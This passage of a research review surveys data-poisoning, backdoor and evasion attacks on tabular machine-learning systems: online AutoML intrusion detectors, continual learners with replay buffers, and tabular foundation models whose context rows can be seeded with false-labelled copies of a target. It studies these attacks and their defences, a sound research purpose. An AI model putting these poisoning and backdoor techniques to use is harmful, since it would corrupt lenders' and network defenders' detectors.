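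Relabelling malware as benign requires a different method, since the attacker has to keep scanners from flagging it. Malware authors who test their programs on scanning sites already try to avoid being flagged. If they succeed, a company that relies on scanners for labels may add the malware to its training data as a benign example.

### Poisoning online AutoML on device traffic

Automated machine learning (AutoML) chooses features and settings for a model with little human involvement. Two 2026 studies attack an online version that learns from IoTID20, a table of traffic from internet-connected devices. Both use the same five learners:

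- A Hoeffding Tree grows one decision tree as records arrive.
- A Hoeffding Adaptive Tree also replaces branches that have become less accurate.
- Leveraging Bagging trains several trees on different random weightings of the records and combines their votes.
- Adaptive Random Forest combines trees that adapt to drift and choose their questions from random sets of features.
- Streaming Random Patches gives each tree a random selection of both records and features.

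The poisoning study is the one by Nwokoye and colleagues in which adversarial training failed to stop label flipping consistently. Its "poisoning rate" is the share of training records that the attacker alters, so at a rate of 1.0 every label is wrong. (The term has no fixed meaning. For Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, a poison rate of 1% means that the system stores 1% of its old records and the attacker flips the labels of all of them.)

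When every label was wrong, Streaming Random Patches with the defence still reached an F1-score of 0.904, probably because the defence flipped the false labels back. Under the strongest noise attack, which added noise to every record, all five learners had lower F1-scores with the defence than without it. The best defended score was 0.933, and the same learner scored 0.937 without the defence.

### What the drift alarms responded to

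Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms from the drift detector EDDM coincided with poisoned records. They found no matches under label flipping and only a few under noise. In one run with 40% of records altered, one of 24 alarms matched.

These figures are hard to believe. If the 24 alarms had occurred at random, about ten would have matched. At a poisoning rate of 1.0, every alarm raised by a training record must match, because every record is poisoned. The researchers may have compared positions in two different sequences of records, such as the training and test data.

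EDDM raised 13 alarms in each of the 14 runs where the learner had exactly the scores of a model that always predicts the more common label, and ten in each of the nine runs where it had the scores of a model that always predicts the rarer one. Such models make errors wherever the other label appears, so the alarms depended only on how the labels were distributed over the stream and would have been the same without an attack.

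### Evasion with one altered column

*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on finished models. It adapts the cost-based approach of Kireev and colleagues, but gives each changed column a cost of one and does not check whether the attacker still gains anything. The attacker tries moving a column up or down by a fifth of its range and keeps the change only if the prediction becomes wrong. In adversarial training, the learner updates on each clean record and then on an attacked version of it.

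| Learner | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 99.3% | 98.5% | 83.4% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 99.3% | 98.5% | 91.4% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 99.4% | 95.7% | Not reported |
| Hoeffding Tree | 98.7% | 96.3% | Not reported |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 98.6% | 93.3% | Not reported |

The figures under attack are for the largest budget, which is enough to change every column. But they are the same for every budget from a tenth of that upwards, because the search never combines changes. Suppose a detector flags connections whose scaled length and packet count add up to more than 1, and a connection scores 1.3. Lowering either feature by 0.2 leaves the total at 1.1, so the search rejects both changes, although together they would bring the total down to 0.9. The results therefore show resistance only to changes in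 a single column, and Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks remain untested.

The altered records may not describe possible traffic either. The search doesn't restrict integer columns to whole numbers or keep related columns consistent, so it could change a connection's total bytes without changing its packet count or average packet size. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* points out that real attack traffic also has to do what the attacker needs. A scan for open ports, for instance, still has to contact many ports.

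An outsider could carry out some version of this attack by changing the traffic they send. But flipping labels, as in the poisoning study, requires access to the labelling system, and at a rate of 1.0 the attacker would have to control all of it.

### Testing in the order that data arrives

Drift makes the order of the data important. If researchers split files at random, a detector may train on newer malware than it faces in the test, and so perform better than it would in use. *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations* (2018) introduced Tesseract, a tool that tests classifiers as if they had been deployed over an extended period.

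Lan and colleagues used random splits, so their results don't show how long the poison would keep working as new apps arrive. Yang and colleagues kept the training files and the later month in chronological order. They measured success on malware from the initial training set, but report similar evasion results on later malware. In the AutoML evasion study, the models had already learned from the records that were attacked, and the defended models had also trained on attacked versions of them. That probably makes the defence look stronger than it would be on new traffic. During the stream, the two best defended learners were less accurate and less stable than their undefended versions.

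Herzog and colleagues kept their data in strict time order, and their best detector reached an F1-score of only 0.481 before any attack. Their evasion rates count only malware that the detector would have caught without the attack, so they leave out malware that an attacker would not need to edit.

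## Poisoning one task in a model trained on a sequence of tasks

An organisation may use continual learning because privacy rules or storage costs prevent it from keeping its old training data. If a lender trains its model on car loans, then mortgages, then business credit, an attacker who controls the data for one of these tasks can also affect what the model does on the others.

The attacker might want the model to forget an earlier task, fail to learn a later one, or do badly on the poisoned task itself. Researchers have tested these attacks mostly on images and sometimes on text. The only test on tabular data seems to be by Ariffin and colleagues, who trained and attacked an intrusion detector. No one seems to have tested them on fraud, loan or health records.

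### Catastrophic forgetting in an intrusion detector

When a neural network trains on a new task, it changes weights that earlier tasks depend on. Without old records to correct these changes, its performance on those tasks can collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and there are three main ways to limit it.

- Replay stores some old records in a buffer and mixes them into later training.
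- Weight penalties discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$ to the error on the new task, where $F_i$ measures how important weight $i$ was and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), penalises changes to the model's outputs instead.
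- Separate parameters give each task its own part of the model, which the developer freezes after training.

Ariffin and colleagues compared replay and penalties on CICIDS2017, a dataset of 1.14 million network connections with 78 features. They divided benign traffic and seven types of attack into four tasks. Benign traffic appeared only in the first task in one version, and in all four in the other, as it would on a real network. The table shows accuracy on all eight classes after the last task.

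| Method | Benign traffic in first task only | Benign traffic in every task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.5% | 77.1% |
| EWC | 3.2% | 77.0% |
| LwF | 7.0% | 78.3% |
| Replay, 1% of old records | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Replay, 10% of old records | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Training on everything at once | 99.97% | 99.6% |

The classes in the last task make up 0.5% of the test records, so the unprotected model in the first column had forgotten all the other classes. The scores near 77% are hardly better, because 77% of the records are benign. Of these methods, only replay worked well, which makes its buffer an obvious target.

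### How the remedies preserve poison

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mechanisms that preserve knowledge can also preserve poison. A poisoned record in the buffer returns in later rounds of training. A penalty that holds weights in place protects any backdoor that relies on them. Later training can't remove a backdoor from a part of the model that the developer has frozen.

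Without such protection, a backdoor may fade. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three standard backdoors in the first of five image tasks, and all three stopped working after two or three more tasks, even though the model used LwF. They then looked for neurons whose weights change little during later training. In one test, the weights of 200 neurons important for the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. Placing the backdoor in these stable neurons made it last under all six continual-learning methods they tested.

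This persistent attack requires more access than supplying bad data does, because the attacker must either control the training for one task or insert malicious code into the software that calculates the model's error. The idea should carry over to neural networks for tabular data, since it depends on how weights change rather than on what the inputs represent. It doesn't apply directly to decision trees, which have no such weights.

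Lin and colleagues propose a defence that first flags any record whose label doesn't belong to the current task. It then splits each class into two clusters and usually treats the tighter one as suspicious, because records with the same trigger tend to resemble each other. They designed the defence for images. Tight clusters would be weaker evidence of poisoning in a loan table, where hundreds of genuine customers may have taken the same standard product.

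### Corrupting the records that an intrusion detector replays

In Ariffin and colleagues' attacks, the attacker can alter the buffer but has no access to the model's parameters. Flipping every stored label reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, even when the buffer held only 1% of the old records. The buffer was the model's only source of information about earlier tasks, so corrupting all of it lowered accuracy as much as having no buffer.

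The model probably still learned part of the newest task, although Ariffin and colleagues conclude that it could not. Its F1-score averaged 0.21 over the eight classes, for a total of about 1.7. No class can score above 1, so the model must have recognised at least two classes to some extent. These were probably the two in the last task, whose records had correct labels.

A defender would notice the first attack immediately. The second attack, a backdoor, adds a pattern to the packet-timing columns of some stored records and labels them benign. Malicious traffic with the same timing pattern then passes as benign. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, and the backdoor's reported success rate was between 95% and 100% in six of nine measurements.

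The other three success rates were 150%, 199% and 220%, which are impossible. Ariffin and colleagues estimated success by comparing the poisoned model's errors with those of a clean model. They attribute these values to ordinary differences between the models and to test records that still carried a trigger from an earlier round. The backdoor clearly worked in some cases, but the rates are unreliable.

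Checking each class separately might not reveal the backdoor. With a 1% buffer, the backdoored model's average F1-score was 0.968, higher than the 0.935 of a clean model with the same buffer size. With a 10% buffer, the backdoor lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.893, which a careful defender should notice.

This trigger is more realistic than most because an attacker can send packets more slowly. However, the experiment changed only the timing columns. Slower packets would also lengthen the connection and reduce its packets per second, so a real trigger would change more of the record.

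A bigger limitation is that the attacker must be able to rewrite the buffer, which an outsider who only sends traffic can't do. If the system picks records at random, the buffer will contain about the same share of poison as the incoming data. The tests also used one dataset, one random seed and the version in which benign traffic appears only once. With correctly labelled benign traffic in every task, flipping the stored labels would probably reduce overall accuracy less.

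Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the buffer and regularly rechecking its contents, but did not test any defence. A hash of the stored records would reveal later tampering, but not poison already in the records when the system stored them.

### Erasing an earlier task

An attacker can also make a model forget earlier tasks by poisoning the data for a new one. *PACOL* (2023) does this either by adding mislabelled records from an earlier task or by slightly altering records so that they push the model away from what it learned before. Both methods worked against weight penalties and against generative replay, in which a second model generates artificial records of earlier tasks so that real ones needn't be stored.

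In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) targeted a single earlier task in models trained with weight penalties. They ran their experiments on variants of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They point out that a developer who no longer has the old data can't measure performance on the old task, so may not notice the damage.

Models trained on tabular data have this problem too. A lender that has deleted its car-loan records can't test whether training on mortgages has damaged the model's predictions for car loans. Even a small set of old records, checked by staff and kept only for testing, would help.

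### Blocking a task that hasn't arrived yet

*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies how poisoning can prevent a model from learning something new. In its example, a cancer detector learns new types of cancer as researchers discover them, and an attacker corrupts one round of training so that the detector fails to learn the next type.

They developed six attacks and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each of the ten tasks introduced one class. They report 4,480 simulations (the individual counts add up to 4,500), half of them without an attack for comparison. They used three continual-learning methods. DER freezes old parts of the model and adds new ones, while iCaRL and ER-ACE replay stored images. The table shows how the attacks affected accuracy on the target task in CIFAR-10.

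| Attack | What the attacker does | Accuracy on the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Gives the previous task's images the target task's label | Fell for all three methods, by up to 40 percentage points for DER |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Replaces the previous task's images with the target task's, but keeps the old labels | Fell in some cases for iCaRL and ER-ACE, but not for DER |
| Attraction-Preceding | Slightly alters the previous task's images to resemble the target class | Unchanged for DER, slightly lower in most cases for ER-ACE, higher in most for iCaRL |
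| Repulsion-Preceding | Slightly alters the previous task's images to look less like the target class | Fell in half the cases for DER, mostly unchanged for the others |
| Attraction-Coincident | Slightly alters the target task's own images to resemble the previous class | Fell to near zero |
| Repulsion-Coincident | Slightly alters the target task's own images to look less like the previous class | Fell to near zero, with one exception |

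The two "coincident" attacks did the most damage. They poison the target task's own data, so they harm the current task rather than block a future one. The two "preceding" attacks leave the target task clean, but their effects were small and inconsistent. Label-Exchange provides the best evidence that an attacker can block future learning, and it also lowered accuracy on MNIST by up to 62 points. Full-Tensor-Exchange lowered MNIST accuracy by up to 60 points when the attacker poisoned the first task and targeted the last.

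Both exchange attacks alter every record in the poisoned task. Label-Exchange also uses a label that isn't due to appear yet, which the first step in Lin and colleagues' defence would catch. Kluss and Bunzel had to work around automatic checks in their software library to run the attack.

In tabular data, an attacker could label known attack traffic as an attack type that an intrusion detector will learn next. This wouldn't work on the lender's model, because all its tasks use the same labels, "repaid" and "charged off". An attacker could instead put mortgage applications with false outcomes into the car-loan data, so that the model learns wrong patterns about mortgages before it starts the mortgage task. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

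### One bad task when the model stores no records

Several of these attacks require knowledge of the model or of other tasks. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker without this knowledge who controls the data for just one task. The attacker corrupts images, for example by blurring them, but leaves their labels correct.

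The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third task. The table shows the final accuracy on the other tasks when the attacker blurred every image in one of the two classes.

| Training method | Earlier tasks, clean | Earlier tasks, attacked | Later tasks, clean | Later tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 93.4% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
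| One task at a time, LwF | 62.3% | 43.8% | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| One task at a time, 2,000 stored images | 73.9% | 73.8% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

The model without stored images got worse on tasks that the attacker had not poisoned. Blurring one class did more damage here than blurring both. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the model learns to tell the classes apart by the blur and then has trouble learning useful features in later tasks.

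Storing 2,000 images prevented the damage to other tasks. Pawlak and colleagues caution that the images from earlier tasks were certain to be clean in this test, because the attacker could poison only one task. A real buffer might contain poisoned data from several tasks.

Strengthening LwF's penalty shifted some of the damage from later tasks to earlier ones. In tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, a penalty ten times stronger increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 percentage points and reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4.

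The attacker has to corrupt nearly all the records in the chosen classes, since corrupting 80% of them was much less effective than corrupting all. Corrupting that many is realistic if one supplier provides all the data for a task. The developer may not notice, because the model does well on test records set aside from the same data, which contain the same corruption.

A supplier of loan data could do something similar by rounding the loan amounts of everyone who defaulted to the nearest thousand dollars. The model might then learn to associate round amounts with default. The same pattern could arise by accident if a lender combined data from two systems. The effect of such rounding on later tasks is untested.

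Pawlak and colleagues' defence saves the model before each task and restores the saved copy if training changes the model's internal activity more than a clean task does. With a simple threshold, this check detected 80% of attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of attacks that corrupted half the classes.

### How one poisoned task fades and repeated poisoning builds up

An invented example shows why the number of poisoned tasks matters. Suppose the model is a single estimate, and each new task moves it 30% of the way to that task's value:

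$$w_t = w_{t-1} + 0.3\,(v_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The correct value is always 0, and the estimate starts there. The attacker shifts the value of a poisoned task by 1. The table shows the error after each task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only task 1 poisoned | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Every task poisoned | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

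After one poisoned task, each clean task removes 30% of the remaining error, leaving about 0.05 after five clean tasks. If the attacker poisons every task, the error approaches 1.

A stronger penalty makes the estimate move less with each task. If it moves only 10% of the way, one poisoned task causes an error of 0.10 instead of 0.30. But after five clean tasks, the error is still 0.059, slightly more than with the weaker penalty.

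### When a model can recover

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extend this reasoning to models with many weights. For each task, the model minimises

$$L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert_{H_t}^2,$$

where $L_t$ is the average error on the task's data and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty resists change in each direction. The attacker poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks by adding a disturbance $\eta_t$ to the data, with a budget $M$ for each poisoned task:

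$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \eta_t \rVert^2 \le M .$$

The attacker can use the budget to shift the data's average or to add zero-mean random noise. Suppose the lender chooses the penalties so that the final estimate is an equally weighted average over all tasks. Independent noise with variance $M$ in every task then adds only $M/T$ to the variance of the estimate, which shrinks as the number of tasks $T$ grows, but a shift of 1 in every task leaves an error of 1 however many tasks there are.

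Hu and Duan call attacks frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed limit. The budget is bounded if it grows more slowly than $T$, and unbounded otherwise.

| Attacks | Budget per task | Type of disturbance | Can the model converge to the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted average | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
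| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Noise only | Yes, and faster with penalties designed for the attack |

"No guarantee" means that for some problems, no choice of penalties ensures convergence. The proof uses a single estimate, as in the example above. A frequent shift is hard to stop because it looks like a genuine change in the data, and drift detectors face the same difficulty.

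### Comparing each task with the one before

The obvious defence against infrequent attacks, rejecting any task that changes the model too much, can also reject clean tasks that correct earlier damage. Task-to-task verification avoids this mistake by combining the last two changes so that the model's earlier state cancels out.

In the example with a single estimate, let $u_{t-1}$ and $u_t$ be the last two changes. The difference between the two tasks' values is

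$$v_t - v_{t-1} = \frac{u_t - 0.7\,u_{t-1}}{0.3}.$$

Suppose an earlier attack has left the estimate at 3. Two clean tasks change it by −0.90 and then −0.63. Both changes are large, but the formula gives 0, so there is no alarm. If the attacker shifts the second task by 1, the second change is only −0.33, but the formula gives 1, so the attack is detected.

An alarm doesn't show which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the system discards both and returns to the model it had before them. The method also can't detect a shift that is the same in both tasks, so it has to catch the shift when it begins.

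Hu and Duan prove that with this defence the expected squared error of the model's weights shrinks at least as fast as

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon T},$$

apart from a constant factor, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed probability of a false alarm. To avoid false alarms over many tasks, the alarm threshold has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. Each of the $K$ poisoned tasks can therefore contain an undetected shift of about that size, but it has a weight of only about $1/T$ in the final model. Multiplying these together and squaring gives the formula.

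With three poisoned tasks, $K^2/T$ falls from 0.09 after 100 tasks to 0.009 after 1,000. If the attacker instead poisons a tenth of all tasks, $K^2/T$ rises from 1 to 10 over the same range, and the guarantee becomes useless.

The proof covers linear regression in which the attacker changes only the outcomes, so it could apply to a simple tabular model that predicts the loss on a loan. It also requires that informative data keep arriving about every combination of features the model uses. If only the first few tasks include self-employed applicants, later tasks can't correct an error about them.

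Hu and Duan tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, splitting each into 100 tasks and poisoning ten at random. The defence detected every attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a model trained without an attack. Without the defence, iCaRL resisted these occasional attacks better than EWC because it stores images. Under frequent noise attacks on CIFAR-100, iCaRL did much worse than the penalty-based methods.

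The proof also assumes that the correct answer is the same for every task, which may not be true for a lender. If mortgages and car loans follow different patterns, the score could jump when the lender moves from one to the other, and the system would discard two clean tasks. The defence suits a lender better if each task covers another month of the same kind of loan.

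## Corrupting the example rows that a tabular foundation model reads

A tabular foundation model keeps its weights fixed and reads the lender's labelled rows, called its context, when it makes a prediction. Anyone who can write to the context can therefore change the next prediction without waiting for the lender to retrain the model. Poisoning an online or continual learner changes the model's weights, so the damage can remain after someone deletes the bad records.

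### How the models predict from labelled rows

TabPFN and TabICL are two families of tabular foundation models trained mostly on synthetic tables. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) describes roughly three steps in each prediction.

1. The model turns every row into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding of a context row includes its label, and the embedding of the row to classify, the query, has none.
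2. A series of attention layers updates the embeddings. In each layer, every row takes in information from the context rows and gives some of them more weight than others.
3. A final step turns the query's embedding into a prediction.

The last step differs between the two families. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model that ends with a weighted vote. The model scores how well each context row $j$ matches the query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. The probability of repayment is then

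$$P(\text{repaid}) = \sum_{j:\, y_j = \text{repaid}} a_j .$$

TabICL instead passes the query's embedding through a small neural network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler rule that nearly reproduces TabICL's answers. The rule averages the final embeddings of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the query. Over 49 datasets, it was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for TabICLv2.

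### A vote over five rows

The following vote is an analogy for attention and doesn't describe how either model works. Suppose a lender has five past loans and wants to score applicant D. Each past loan's vote has a weight of $e^{-\text{distance}}$, so loans more like D's count for more.

| Past loan | Distance from D | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Charged off | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Charged off | 0.497 |
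| 3 | 1.2 | Repaid | 0.301 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Charged off | 0.223 |
| 5 | 2.0 | Repaid | 0.135 |

The repaid loans have 0.436 of a total weight of 1.763, or 24.8%, so the lender rejects D. An attacker then adds a copy of D's application with the label "repaid". The copy's distance from D is 0 and its weight is 1, so the repaid share becomes $1.436/2.763 = 52.0\%$ and the lender accepts D. The copy would hardly matter for an applicant at a distance of 4 from it, because its weight would be only 0.018.

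If the lender deletes the copy, the share returns to exactly 24.8%, because the copy never changed the rule. The same is true of a foundation model that rereads its context for every prediction.

Deletion may take longer to work in practice. TabPFN can process the context once and store the results to speed up later predictions, and a deleted row would keep its influence until the lender rebuilt the store. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that rebuilding it for a million rows takes about 107 seconds for one of the eight versions of the model that TabPFN averages by default. The developers also offer to convert the model's behaviour on a table into an ordinary tree ensemble or small network. Deleting a context row would not change the converted model, so the lender would have to repeat the conversion.

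### Copying the target with a false label

Alparslan tested this attack on TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, using 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical features. The attacker knows the features of one target row before the model classifies it, perhaps because the attacker submitted it. The attacker overwrites one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target's features, each with the wrong label. This requires no access to the model. The contexts had 432 to 2,400 rows, so five copies made up at most 1.2% of them.

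The table shows how often the attack reversed a correct prediction, averaged over the datasets. Alparslan also trained three ordinary models, including one built with the boosted-tree library CatBoost, on the same altered rows.

| False copies | TabICLv2 | TabPFN-3.5 | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
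| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

Foundation models are therefore not unusually easy to fool with false copies. The random forest did worst, probably because of how it trains. Each tree uses a random resample that contains any given row about 63% of the time, and keeps splitting until every leaf has only one label. In a tree whose sample includes the false copy, the target reaches the same leaf as the copy and gets the false label. Most of the trees therefore give the wrong answer. The attack on a foundation model differs in timing, because the attacker can add the copy just before the prediction and delete it just afterwards.

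How often a single copy worked varied widely between datasets. One copy always reversed the prediction on a table of ozone levels, but on one credit table it reversed only 3% of predictions by TabICLv2 and 15% by TabPFN-3.5. Three copies raised those rates to 90% and 73%.

Alparslan repeated every attack with the true label on the copies. These copies reversed only one correct prediction across all datasets and models, so the original attacks worked because of the false label. A single copy with the true label corrected about four in five of the foundation models' mistakes. A single copy with a false label failed whenever the context contained a genuine record with the same features and the true label, although several such copies could sometimes outweigh that record.

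The attack hardly affected other predictions. Alparslan measured how often each foundation model ranked a random row from one class above a random row from the other. The attack changed this rate by at most 0.1 percentage points on average, so a lender that monitors overall performance would miss it.

In an untargeted poisoning attack, Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the context rows closest to the rest of the data. This lowered overall accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2. XGBoost lost 4.8 points when they trained it on the same rows.

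### What the copy does inside each model

In the five-row vote, the copy takes weight from every other row. It receives 36.2% of the total, and the share held by genuine repaid loans falls from 24.8% to 15.8%. In TabPFN-3.5, a single copy that reversed a prediction received 31% of the weight on average, too little to decide the outcome alone, but the share held by genuine rows with the wrong label rose from 11% to 45%. The copy changed how well the target matched other rows, which can't happen in the simple vote.

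In TabICLv2, the copy turned the target's embedding towards the average of the wrong class. The class averages barely moved, because the copy was only one row among many. A lender therefore couldn't detect the attack by checking whether the averages had shifted.

### False labels, triggers and biased selection

In the copying attack, the attacker must use a false label and know the query in advance. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared four attacks with other requirements. They used two tables of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, and gave 2,000 labelled connections, half of them malicious, to TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL as context.

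- Label flipping marks some malicious context rows as benign.
- A context backdoor puts a trigger into some rows and labels them benign, in the hope that malicious traffic with the same trigger will pass. The trigger sets chosen features to ten standard deviations above their average.
- Selection changes no features or labels. The attacker fills part of the context with genuine rows that lie unusually close to a row of the other class.
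- Evasion leaves the context alone and changes the query.

The table shows the results of the three context attacks on CIC-IDS2017.

| Attack | Needs false labels? | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 20% rate | Yes | Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Backdoor in 10 of 2,000 rows | Yes | Malicious traffic with the trigger that passes | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Selection of 20% of the context | No | Overall accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |

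Results on N-BaIoT were similar. The backdoor was by far the most efficient attack, and accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99% even when a fifth of the context contained triggers. However, a simple range check might catch the trigger values, which are ten standard deviations from the average. Nassiri and colleagues also list weaker triggers but give no separate results for them.

XGBoost had a backdoor success rate of zero, but only because the researchers trained it on clean rows. This confirms that the attack works through the context. It doesn't show that XGBoost resists backdoors. A fair test of that would train XGBoost on the poisoned rows, as Alparslan did with other models.

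For selection, the researchers did train XGBoost on the chosen rows, and its accuracy also barely changed. They caution that they tried only one way of choosing rows. The test was also easy to pass, because all three models were already more than 99% accurate and at least 80% of the context remained a random, balanced sample.

A selector with a particular target might do better. In the five-row vote, leaving out loans 1 and 2 raises the repaid share from 24.8% to 66.2%, even though every remaining label is true. In a context of thousands of rows, the attacker would probably have to leave out many more rows. Nassiri and colleagues did not test this kind of omission.

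Features can also change while the labels stay correct. Biloš and colleagues replaced the values in each column with their ranks, as might happen if a supplier sent each applicant's income rank instead of their income. Accuracy fell by 8.0 percentage points for TabPFNv2, 10.1 for TabICLv2 and about 7.5 for XGBoost. It fell by only 0.4 for Mitra, a foundation model that already transforms its inputs in a similar way.

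### Evasion when the context is clean

Nassiri and colleagues compared evasion attacks with random noise of the same maximum size. On CIC-IDS2017, the best attack beat noise by 38.0 percentage points against TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 against XGBoost. TabICL was so sensitive that large random changes fooled it almost as often as designed ones. But the attack could change any feature independently, so the altered rows may not describe network traffic that could occur.

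Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, enforced feasibility constraints using the combined gradient and genetic search that Simonetto and colleagues had developed for ordinary models. Their attacker knows the model's weights and the whole context but can change only the query. The table gives the share of examples in the attacked class, such as loans the lender should reject, that each model still classified correctly. The last column shows the effect of a defence that changes the context.

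| Data | Model | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 41.2% |
| Lending Club loans | TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 39.6% |
| Phishing addresses | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 25.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing addresses | TabICL | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.6% |
| Intensive-care patients | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 30.8% | 51.5% |
| Intensive-care patients | TabICL | 75.5% | 30.5% | 54.7% |

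XGBoost was about as vulnerable, at 10.3%, 16.3% and 35.7% on the three datasets under attack.

An attacker can also use a foundation model to prepare attacks on someone else's model. The foundation model needs no training, only labelled rows similar to the victim's. Djilani and colleagues altered loan records to fool TabPFNv2 and then gave them to tree models. The share classified correctly fell from 64.6% to 30.8% for a random forest and from 67.9% to 32.7% for XGBoost. The method isn't reliable, because the random forest still classified 82.2% of phishing addresses correctly. Loan records altered to fool VIME, an ordinary neural network, were more effective than those altered to fool TabPFNv2, reducing the share to 6.5% for the random forest and 10.2% for XGBoost.

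Keeping the context secret offers some protection. Prior Labs publishes its model's weights, and *TabICLv2* (2026) describes open code for that model, so the context may be the only part an attacker lacks. When the attacker prepared loan records using TabPFNv2 and the victim model's exact context, the victim model's accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the context.

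### Putting attacked rows into the context as a defence

The defence in the table is a form of adversarial training that does not change the model's weights. The lender splits its context into five parts and runs the evasion attack on the rows in one part, using the other four as context. It then replaces the original rows with the attacked versions, keeps their correct labels, and moves on to the next part. It repeats the whole process up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the original record, so the changes don't accumulate.

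The five-row vote suggests why this defence can work. An evasion attack moves a bad loan to a place where most nearby rows are labelled "repaid", and the defence adds correctly labelled bad loans in such places. Alparslan's copies with true labels corrected mistakes in much the same way.

Djilani and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training, which changes the model's weights. It was much less effective than altering the context, raising TabPFNv2's result on attacked loans only from 9.0% to 12.0%. The altered context reduced accuracy on clean records by at most about two percentage points. But some specialised neural networks, such as TabTransformer, still did better on the loans when they were adversarially trained. A lender that adds new rows every day would also have to keep repeating the alteration, since the new rows would be unprotected.

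This defence assumes that the labels are true. Djilani and colleagues suggest that it might also help against poisoning, but they do not test this. If an attacker had already added a copy with a false label, the defence would alter the copy's features and keep the label.

### Who could write to the context

An attacker's opportunities depend on whether the context is frozen or live. A lender with a frozen context checks a set of rows once and uses it for every prediction, so an attacker has to corrupt the rows before the check. A live context comes straight from a working database, so a new row can affect the next prediction.

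| Position | What they could change | Most suitable attack | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who records loan outcomes | Rows and labels | False copy of an application | The lender's access records |
| Data supplier | Many rows and labels | Backdoor | An accomplice must submit a record with the trigger |
| Customer whose records the lender stores | Their own features | A genuine record with a useful label | The outcome normally decides the label |
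| Person who controls which rows the model reads | Membership of the context | Omission of unhelpful rows | No test has shown that it works |

Alparslan considers the employee's position the easiest, because someone who records outcomes could also submit an application. A supplier usually doesn't know who will apply next month, so exact copies are impractical. A backdoor avoids this problem because the supplier chooses the trigger in advance.

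Some systems retrieve only the rows most similar to each query. An exact copy of the query is then certain to enter the context. The context also contains fewer genuine rows to offset the copy, but they are the ones most similar to the query. The net effect on the attack's success rate is unknown.

Alparslan recommends limiting who can write to the source of the context and logging the rows used for each prediction. Without a log, an attacker who deletes the false copy afterwards also deletes the evidence. The lender can also check for exact duplicates of the query before each prediction. In the experiments, this check found every false copy. It also flagged 2% of ordinary queries on average, but 29% on a table of mammography results.

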